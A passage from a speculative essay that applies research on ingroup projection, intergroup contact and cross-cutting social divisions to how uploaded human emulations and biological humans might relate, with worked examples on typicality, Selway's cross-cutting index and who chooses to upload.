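These studies don't give biological humans a reason to stop calling emulations human, but they suggest that the reasons for saying it matter. An appeal to shared humanity protects an emulation when it is used to argue against deleting her, but it protects whoever deleted her when it is used as an excuse, as in "we're only human."

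### Each side's idea of a proper human

Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel raised a deeper objection in 1999 with their ingroup projection model. They argue that people judge two groups by how closely each resembles the ideal member of the wider group that includes both. People also tend to imagine that ideal member as someone like themselves (ingroup projection), so members of the other group seem to fall short.

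Wenzel and colleagues describe several studies of this. When researchers asked riders of chopper and sports motorcycles what bikers in general were like, each group rated its own kind as more typical of bikers than the other group rated it. In another study, Germans compared themselves with either Italians or the British. Those who compared themselves with Italians saw Germans as more orderly and punctual, and then saw Europeans that way too. Those who compared themselves with the British saw Germans as easygoing and companionable, and then described Europeans the same way.

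Seeing one's own group as more typical of a shared identity can affect how people feel about outsiders. In one experiment, Germans argued either that Germans were more typical Europeans than the British were, or that both were very typical. Those who argued that Germans were more typical then had more biased attitudes towards the British. The final sample was only 48 people, but across many studies Wenzel and colleagues found a moderate link between seeing one's own group as more typical and disliking the other group.

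People also project their own group's traits onto humanity as a whole. Reese, Berthold and Steffens (2016), in *As high as it gets*, found that people from a developed country thought their own group was more typical of all humans than people in developing countries were. Bilewicz and Bilewicz note that the Romani word "Rom" means "man" or "person".

A worked example shows how emulations and biological humans could each conclude that they were the proper humans. Researchers often measure how typical a group is by asking people to rate both the group and the wider category on a list of attributes. They square the difference on each attribute, add up the squares and take the square root. The smaller the result, the more typical the group. Here are some invented ratings from 1 to 7, on which both sides agree about what each group is like:

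| | Lives in a body of flesh | Loves a family | Overcomes natural limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Emulations | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| The ideal human, according to a biological human | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| The ideal human, according to an emulation | 3 | 6 | 7 |

By the biological human's standard, biological humans are 1 away from the ideal and emulations are 5.83 away. By the emulation's standard, emulations are 2 away and biological humans are 5 away. The biological human thinks emulations have lost something essential, while the emulation thinks biological humans haven't yet done what humans are supposed to do. They agree about love, so it doesn't affect the result.

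People don't judge outsiders this way if they don't expect them to meet the same standard. For example, people don't think less of an artificial mind for having no childhood. But an emulation who insists that she is human invites others to judge her as one, and those who think being human requires a body may see her as a defective human instead of a good example of something else. Wenzel and colleagues consider whether two groups might get on better if they stopped seeing themselves as part of the same category, but they reject the idea because people would also lose the sympathy and the claim to equal rights that come with sharing one.

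The model also predicts that people with a dual identity, who identify strongly with both a subgroup and the larger group, will tend to see their own subgroup as more typical of the larger group. In one of the studies, Germans who identified strongly with both Germany and Europe saw Germans as more typical Europeans, relative to Poles, than other participants did. This is worrying because someone who cared deeply about both humanity and having a body might be the most reluctant to accept emulations as fully human.

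Emulations might not convince even themselves that they are fully human. Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji found in 2005 that white Americans associated being American more with white people than with Black or Asian people, and that Asian Americans also associated it more with white people than with their own group. Similarly, a new emulation would remember a lifetime of thinking of humans as having bodies, and might privately agree that she was an atypical human.

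People project less when they think the wider group has no single ideal. In one study, 63 Germans received false feedback suggesting either that people agreed about what Europeans were like or that they didn't. In another, 88 people explained either Europe's unity or its diversity. Germans saw themselves as less typical of Europeans, relative to Poles, when they thought there was little agreement or had described Europe as diverse. Neither study found that this directly improved overall attitudes towards Poles, though a later study that compared Germans with the British or Italians did find a direct improvement.

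### The cost of harmony

The other main objection is that friendliness between the groups might make an unfair arrangement easier to keep. Suppose the hospital holds a day for emulated and biological nurses to discuss what they have in common, such as difficult surgeons, and they get along well. The emulated nurses might then expect the biological nurses to support them on pay, and put off their strike.

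In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) put people into groups with more or less power and had the groups meet to discuss either what they had in common or how they differed. Members of the weaker groups who had discussed common ground expected fairer treatment from the stronger groups, but Bilewicz and Bilewicz note that the stronger groups gave them no more than they gave after a discussion of differences.

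Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Israeli Arabs. Those who had more positive contact with Jews were more likely to see Jews as fair, and those who did were less supportive of social change. A survey can't show that contact caused either attitude.

Appeals to humanity may have the same effect on people with a grievance. *Appealing to common humanity increases forgiveness but reduces collective action among victims* (Greenaway, Quinn and Louis, 2011) reports an experiment with 109 members of a group that had suffered historical atrocities, whom Bilewicz and Bilewicz identify as indigenous Australians. An appeal to common humanity made them more forgiving of the perpetrators but less willing to act together for their own group.

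This may not hold for every group. Uluğ, Acar and colleagues, including Greenaway, tried the same thing in three experiments with 569 Alevis, a religious minority found mainly in Turkey, and found no effect on forgiveness or willingness to act (*The effect of common humanity on forgiveness and collective action*, 2026). The first experiment failed to get participants to think in terms of common humanity. Alevis told the researchers that their community valued being humanist and peaceful, so a reminder that everyone is human may have added little, but the third experiment found no sign that these values explained the result.

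The largest test of the harmony objection, *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022), combines 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups. Those who had more contact with the advantaged group saw slightly less injustice (average correlation −0.07) and were slightly less willing to act together (−0.06) or support policies (−0.07) to help their group. With a correlation of −0.07, about 48% of the people with more contact than average would also see more injustice than average, compared with 50% if there were no link.

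Even this link might exist only because people who have many good experiences with the other group tend to have fewer bad ones, and bad experiences make people want change. When Reimer and Sengupta took bad experiences into account, good ones were no longer linked to wanting change. So friendly contact between emulations and biological humans probably wouldn't do much to stop emulations from complaining.

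Most of these studies, however, were about contact in general, not meetings where someone steers the conversation towards common ground. An employer who organised such a meeting instead of paying people would still deserve suspicion. If the hospital started paying its emulated nurses the same month, their high expectations would be correct, and the harmony would not leave them worse off.

### Definitions of "human" that include emulations

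For "human" to work as a shared identity, people need an idea of what a human is that doesn't depend on having a body. That idea could depend on descent, memory or relationships, and different minds would count as human under each.

| What makes someone human | A typical emulation | A newborn baby | An artificial mind with close human friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of flesh | No | Yes | No |
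| Descent, by birth or copying, from a biological human | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memories of a human life | Yes | No | No |
| Close relationships with people | Usually | Yes | Possibly |

Memory, more than anything else, makes an emulation seem like the person she was copied from, but it would be a terrible test of who is human because it leaves out babies and could leave out people with severe dementia. Relationships are a better guide to how families would feel, but a test based on them would make someone's humanity depend on whether anybody loved her. It might also count artificial minds as human, which some people would see as an advantage.

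Descent seems the most practical way to define who is human. A court could check where an emulation's file came from without deciding what she feels. Descent also avoids a problem that Bilewicz and Bilewicz raise about definitions based on traits. People in Australia, China and Italy largely agree that emotions and free will separate humans from robots, but people who agree on the traits can still think their own group has more of them. Descent leaves less to argue about, because whether an emulation was copied from a human is a yes-or-no question.

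Defining humans by descent also resembles an approach that Mummendey and Wenzel thought might reduce projection. They suggested defining the wider group by very little, such as defining a German only as someone with a German passport. When Wenzel and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2007, nobody had tested this. Descent would also count an emulation as human if her file could be traced to a person, even after developers had edited out her fear, her humour and her love for her children. Some people would think she was no longer human after those edits.

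Bilewicz and Bilewicz prefer to leave humanity undefined. They borrow Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which members of a family look alike without all sharing any one feature. Beata resembles her original in her memories, her daughter in her sense of humour, and her biological colleagues in her work. The studies of Europeans suggest that a loose idea of humanity might help people stop measuring one another against a single model. But a judge in Boise needs a definite rule to decide whether a nurse may sue for her wages, so it might make sense to keep the everyday meaning loose and put a simple rule in the law.

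Bilewicz and Bilewicz also suggest stressing how much humans have in common with other animals, since this seems to improve attitudes towards marginalised people. That would be a mistake here, because the more people think of humans as animals, which have bodies, eat and grow old, the less human an emulation will seem.

A good definition of "human" may not settle everything, because people use the word in more than one way. Phillips argues in *'They're Not True Humans'* that people can grant that someone is human in a descriptive sense while denying it in a sense that depends on moral character. With emulations they might do the reverse. A neighbour could doubt that Beata is biologically human but still call her more human than the landlord who turned her away, though this wouldn't get her the flat.

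### Names, programmes and passports

Names might help people keep both identities in mind. "Emulated human" makes clear that emulations are a subgroup of humans, while "emulation" leaves open whether they are human. The term would work better if people also said "biological human". If only one group gets an adjective, the other looks like the normal kind, just as "woman doctor" suggests that doctors are usually men. Nobody has tested these terms, and new names would probably achieve little if the law still treated emulations as equipment.

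Programmes that encourage a shared identity have had some success outside the laboratory. Green Circle, an American school programme, encourages young children to widen the circle of people they care about. When Gaertner, Dovidio and their colleagues tested it, children who took part became more willing to pick a child of another race or sex as the one they would most like to play with.

Online programmes could suit emulations even better, because neither side would need to see the other's body. Manfredi and colleagues describe programmes in which participants first get to know one another as individuals, then learn to think of one another as members of their groups, and finally work together on a shared task. Fiona White and Hisham Abu-Rayya tried this in Australia with Muslim and Catholic pupils from separate schools, who worked together as fellow Australians. In a follow-up published in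 2014, they reported that the reduction in bias had lasted a year.

These results are some evidence that dual identity can work in real life. But the participants were young, and the programmes didn't have to persuade anyone that the other children were human. Nobody seems to have made "human" the shared identity for adults in conflict and then followed them for years.

Shared citizenship would do more than a programme could, because it comes with rights. Research on projection finds that people tend to think more typical members of a group deserve more from it, but a citizen who is unlike her neighbours still has one vote, like everyone else. Citizenship would also answer much of the harmony objection, since it would give emulations the rights they might otherwise have to stop asking for.

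Citizenship wouldn't make biological humans see emulations as typical humans. After Germany reunified in 1990, East and West Germans shared a passport, a constitution and a language. A study published in 2004 found that both groups still saw West Germans as more typical Germans, though West Germans saw a larger difference. But East Germans could vote, sue their employers and move to Munich even though they were seen as less typical.

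## Memberships that cross the line between emulations and biological humans

East and West Germans also had memberships that crossed the old border. A Lutheran from Leipzig could follow the service in Hamburg, and dentists in both cities shared a profession. Political scientists call these memberships cross-cutting. Seymour Martin Lipset argued in 1960 that they soften conflict, since people who oppose each other on one question may be on the same side on the next.

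Unlike a shared human identity, religion or profession would divide both populations into groups that include emulations and biological humans. Beata would then have something in common with a biological Catholic that she didn't have with an emulated Buddhist.

### People who share one membership, and people who share neither

Deschamps and Doise (1978) argue in *Crossed category memberships in intergroup relations* that people tend to exaggerate the differences between two groups and the similarities within each. If a second division runs across the first, these exaggerations work against each other. Beata sees a biological Catholic as unlike her in substrate and like her in religion, so the difference in substrate should look smaller.

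Experimenters tested this on children playing pencil-and-paper games. When only sex distinguished the children, boys and girls each thought their own sex had done better. When the experimenters also split them into red and blue groups that each included boys and girls, this bias disappeared.

But a second division also creates pairs of people who share neither membership, such as an emulated Catholic and a biological Protestant. Mullen, Migdal and Hewstone (2001) pooled the experiments on crossed memberships in *Crossed categorization versus simple categorization and intergroup evaluations*. Prati, Crisp and Rubini report in *40 Years of Multiple Social Categorization* that, compared with when there was only one division, people showed less bias against those who shared one of their two memberships and more against those who shared neither. Mullen and his colleagues concluded that crossing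 "does not eliminate ingroup bias by any definition of the term".

Other experiments suggest why. In *Crossed-categorization, evaluation, and face recognition*, each membership a person shared with the participant improved the participant's opinion of him, each one he didn't share lowered it, and these effects added up. *The crossed categorization hypothesis* reports two experiments, one crossing race with sex and the other crossing relationship status with the size of a person's home town. In both, people sorted others into categories less when the categories crossed, but they were no less biased. So Beata's colleagues might think about substrate less often and still favour their own kind as much as before.

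### How far two lines cross

The political scientist Joel Selway devised an index of how far two divisions cross. Selway (2011), in *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures*, asks whether knowing a person's group on one division tells us anything about her group on the other. If it tells us nothing, the divisions cross perfectly and the index is 1. If it tells us everything, they coincide and the index is 0. The formula is:

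cross-cutting index = 1 − V, where V = √(χ² ÷ (n × m))

V is Cramér's V, a standard statistic, n is the number of people, and m is one less than the number of groups in whichever division has fewer. To calculate χ² (chi-squared), we count the people in each combination of groups, such as emulated Catholics, and work out how many we would expect if the two divisions were unrelated. For each combination, we square the difference between these numbers and divide by the expected number, then add up the results.

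Imagine two towns, each with 50 emulations, 50 biological humans and two religions:

| | Emulated Catholics | Emulated Protestants | Biological Catholics | Biological Protestants | V | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed town | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Sorted town | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In both towns half the people are emulations and half are Catholics, so we would expect 25 people in each combination if the two memberships were unrelated. The mixed town has exactly that, so χ² and V are both 0. In the sorted town each of the four counts is off by 20 and adds 20² ÷ 25 = 16 to χ², for a total of 64. Dividing by 100 people (m is 1) gives 0.64, and V is the square root of that, 0.8.

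We can also use the towns to work out what the laboratory results imply. Suppose each emulation rates everyone out of 10 and takes off one point for each membership they don't share. If nobody cared about religion, emulations would rate each other 10 and biological humans 9, a gap of 1. If religion counts too, emulations in the mixed town would on average rate other emulations 9.5 and biological humans 8.5, so the gap is still 1. In the sorted town the averages are 9.82 and 8.18, and the gap grows to 1.64.

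If memberships simply add up, a crossing division doesn't reduce the average bias between emulations and biological humans. It only avoids the extra bias that a coinciding division would add. But an emulated Catholic in the mixed town would rate a biological Catholic and an emulated Protestant equally, at 9, so it would no longer be obvious where she should look for allies.

This assumes that substrate and religion matter equally. Grigoryan (2019), in *Crossed categorization outside the lab*, points out that real categories can differ in importance, and that crossing them is a good way to measure the difference. If an emulated Catholic took off three points for an unshared substrate and one for an unshared religion, she would rate a biological Catholic 7 and an emulated Protestant 9. She would rate biological Catholics slightly above other biological humans, but below every emulation.

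### Cross-cutting divisions and civil war

The effects look much larger in studies of whole countries. *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War* (Gubler and Selway, 2012) used data from more than 100 countries and found that civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely to break out where class, region and religion cut across ethnicity. At that ratio, if a country whose divisions coincided had a 6% chance of civil war in a decade, a similar country whose divisions crossed would have about a 0.5% chance.

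They explain this by the difficulties a rebel leader faces. When an ethnic group includes rich and poor people of several religions in several regions, fewer of its members identify with a nationalist cause. The leader also finds it harder to keep members in line, and news travels less well within the group.

Some of these obstacles would be weaker for emulations. An organiser in the mixed town would still have to win over Catholics and Protestants who disagreed about most things. But if all 50 emulations ran in one data centre, she could talk to every one of them in an afternoon, or in seconds of ordinary clock time if they all ran fast.

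*Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017) looked at people's values instead of their religion or income. In surveys from 76 countries, values varied more within ethnic groups than between them. Outcomes such as civil conflict were worse in countries where ethnicity and values overlapped more. This fits the idea that the number of groups in a country matters less than whether its divisions coincide.

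None of this proves that cross-cutting divisions prevent wars. Divisions often coincide because one group conquered, expelled or segregated another, and those events cause grievances of their own. War can also make divisions coincide, as people flee to areas where their own group is the majority. Selway built his measure from opinion surveys, which he acknowledges in *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset* (2010) may leave out countries that have recently had a civil war. In that article, the crossing of religion and ethnicity mattered in combination with how ethnically fragmented the country was.

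The evidence is also weaker for smaller conflicts. Selway (2017), in *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict*, reviewed more than 50 studies of inequality between groups, which arises when wealth or power lines up with identity. He concluded that we can be certain only that economic and political inequality between ethnic groups, measured across a whole country, makes civil war more likely. Studies of riots disagree even within the same country, with some finding that inequality increases violence and others that it reduces violence or makes no difference. This gap matters because conflict between emulations and biological humans would probably lead to riots or sabotage long before civil war.

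Cross-cutting divisions could also change who fights whom. In *Ethnicity, class, and civil war*, Siroky and Hechter look to the relationship between ethnic and class divisions to explain why some countries suffer ethnic conflict and others class conflict. If both emulations and biological humans had rich and poor members, the poor of both kinds might unite against the rich of both kinds. That would be good for relations between emulations and biological humans, but it might not reduce conflict overall.

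### What happened when American identities lined up

In the United States, political divisions that used to cross have come to coincide. Fifty years ago there were many conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans, and now there are few. Mason (2015), in *I Disrespectfully Agree*, used national election surveys from 1972 to 2004, with 9,858 respondents, to see what this sorting does to people. She estimated how two strong partisans would differ if both held average views on policy but only one had an ideology that matched the party:

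| | Ideology poorly matched to party | Ideology well matched to party |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in warmth towards the two parties (0 to 1) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gap in likes and dislikes about the two parties (0 to 1) | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Political activity (0 to 1) | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Chance of feeling angry at the other party's presidential candidate | 32% | 55% |

People whose identities line up are angrier at the other side, even when their opinions about policy are no more extreme. If the same is true of emulations, their relations with biological humans could worsen without any new disagreement.

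These numbers are hard to interpret because Mason's measure of sorting multiplies how well a person's party and ideology match by how strongly she holds each. A strong Democrat could get a low score because she was conservative or because she hardly thought of herself as liberal or conservative. In the second case, she might be calmer simply because she cares less about politics.

In *A Cross-Cutting Calm*, Mason (2016) also ran an experiment with 1,100 American adults, some of whom read a mock blog message that threatened their party or its policies. People whose racial, religious and political identities conflicted reacted with much less anger than people whose identities lined up. But she couldn't assign identities at random. The participants who read no message didn't answer the questions about their feelings, so we can't tell whether the message made the others angry or they were angry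 already.

In his master's thesis at McGill University, *Measuring Social Sorting and Its Association With Affective Polarization*, Bergeron-Boutin (2024) reanalyzed the same election surveys, measuring sorting by how easily a statistical model can guess someone's party from her social groups. By that measure, sorting has increased only modestly since the 1970s unless we count ideology as a social group, which Bergeron-Boutin thinks we shouldn't. He found only suggestive evidence that highly sorted people dislike the other party more.

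Political parties could come to divide along the line between emulations and biological humans much faster than religions could. Emulations who had been split between two parties could all end up on one side after a single election. Suppose one large party promises emulations citizenship and the other promises to refuse it. Most emulations would support the first party whatever they thought about taxes or abortion, and emulated conservatives would have to choose between their principles and citizenship. People in the second party would soon think of emulations as supporters of the first.

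### Seeing one's own groups as different people

Memberships can cross without people noticing. In *Social Identity Complexity* (2002), Sonia Roccas and Marilynn Brewer describe how people combine their own groups in their minds. Beata, a Polish Catholic, could think of Poles and Catholics as more or less the same people. Her "us" would then be Polish Catholics, leaving out both a Polish atheist and a Filipino Catholic. Or she could think of Poles and Catholics as two separate groups, and count the atheist as a fellow Pole and the Filipino as a fellow Catholic. Roccas and Brewer call the second kind of identity more complex, and it is also more inclusive.

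Their first studies linked complexity to tolerance of outsiders, to personal values and to stress. Prati and her colleagues describe later research that found that people with more complex identities were more supportive of multiculturalism. Muslim immigrants in the Netherlands who saw less overlap among their groups kept less distance from the Dutch. These are correlations, and tolerant people may make more varied friends and so learn that their groups don't overlap.

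Being in a minority may make people see more overlap among their groups. An Australian study, also called *Social identity complexity*, found that Asian-Australian students saw significantly more overlap than Anglo-Australian students did. Minority members may often be right about this, if they live near one another and go to the same schools and clubs.

Copying would make this overlap extreme. If six copies of Beata worked together and saw few other people, nearly every Catholic each copy talked to would also be Polish, a nurse, an emulation and a copy of Beata. Each copy would have as many memberships as the original Beata but meet mostly the same five people in all of them. Attending Sunday Mass with biological humans would add more complexity to her identity than joining another club in the data centre.

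Describing someone by many memberships also seems to help. Prati and her colleagues cite experiments in which people were less biased against an outsider when they learned five of his memberships than when they learned one. People seem to stop relying on categories when there are that many to track, and judge the individual instead. So a hospital might introduce Beata as a nurse, a Catholic, a mother, a Pole and an emulation. The risk, as with a shared identity, is that patients who like her will see her as an exception among emulations.

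Some people could belong to both groups. Prati and her colleagues call groups of such people gateway groups, and give the example of Arab citizens of Israel, who may identify as both Israeli and Arab. In research by Aharon Levy and others, the presence of a gateway group improved how people felt and behaved towards the other side. People with half their neurons replaced by chips might form a gateway group between emulations and biological humans, as might biological people who talk every evening to their own emulations.

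### How the choice of who uploads affects the lines

Whether the world would resemble the mixed town or the sorted one depends heavily on who uploads. If one in ten people in every religion, nation and class uploaded, the emulations would have the same mix of memberships as everyone else, and every index would start at 1.

Religions will probably differ on uploading. Most Catholic writing on the subject is against it, but other churches might allow it. Suppose a country has 50,000 Catholics and 50,000 Protestants, and that scanning destroys the brain. If 2% of the Catholics and 20% of the Protestants upload, there will be 1,000 emulated Catholics and 10,000 emulated Protestants.

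The index for that country is high, at 0.71, even though ten out of every eleven emulations are Protestants, because the far more numerous biological humans include plenty of both religions. It would be 0.65 even if every emulation were a Protestant. So while emulations are a small minority, we should look at the religious makeup of the emulations as well as the index. A biological Catholic in this country would share neither substrate nor religion with ten out of eleven emulations, and the experiments suggest he would treat those emulations worst.

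If most emulations descend from a few originals, as Hanson forecasts, chance becomes a bigger problem. If a thousand people chosen at random upload from an evenly divided country, almost certainly between 45% and 55% of them will be Catholics. If only five people upload and each becomes a million copies, the chance that at least four of the five have the same religion is more than one in three. Employers also wouldn't choose at random, because they would want productive people who accept being copied, and they might find them in a few professions and a few rich countries. Religion, nationality, class and profession could then all coincide with substrate.

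Copying would also weaken emulations' ties to biological humans, even where the two still shared memberships. A million copies of Beata would all be Catholics from Kraków, but Kraków has only about 800,000 people. Most of the copies could never have a friend there, and Beata's daughter couldn't keep in touch with all of them. Researchers who count shared memberships in biological populations can assume that a group's members have some chance of meeting.

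Divisions that cross at first could later coincide. If Hanson is right about the economy, all 50 emulations in the mixed town might live on wages, while 40 of the biological humans live on investments and 10 on wages. The index would then be 0.18 for class, though still 1 for religion. Emulations and biological humans could also end up in different regions if companies put data centres wherever electricity is cheap. Class and region are two of the three divisions in Gubler and Selway's study, so sharing a religion might not be enough.

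Governments could influence some of this by paying for scans for people who can't afford them or limiting how many copies anyone may make. They could also let emulations buy shares, so that some would have the same interests as biological investors. A nurses' union that admitted both kinds of nurse would give its members something to win or lose together.

### Divisions that only emulations have

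Clan and speed would divide emulations from one another without linking any of them to biological humans. If no emulation ran at human speed, the index for speed would be 0, however many speeds the emulations ran at. If 20 of the town's 50 emulations ran at human speed, the index would rise to 0.35, because those 20 would share that speed with their biological neighbours.

Such divisions might still make conflict less likely, since quarrelling clans would find it hard to act together. As in Hartstone and Augoustinos's experiment with three groups, several clans and the biological humans might not split into two camps. If the town had to cut its data centre's power use, for example, fast emulations might want to limit the number of copies, while large clans might want to limit speed. They could argue over this for subjective years without blaming the biological humans.

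Small clans might ally with biological workers against large ones for a while, but biological humans would have no reason to care about the outcome of most quarrels among emulations. If the town later voted on whether to switch the data centre off permanently, a biological nurse might vote no because she and Beata belonged to the same union. The argument between the fast emulations and the large clans wouldn't persuade her to vote no.
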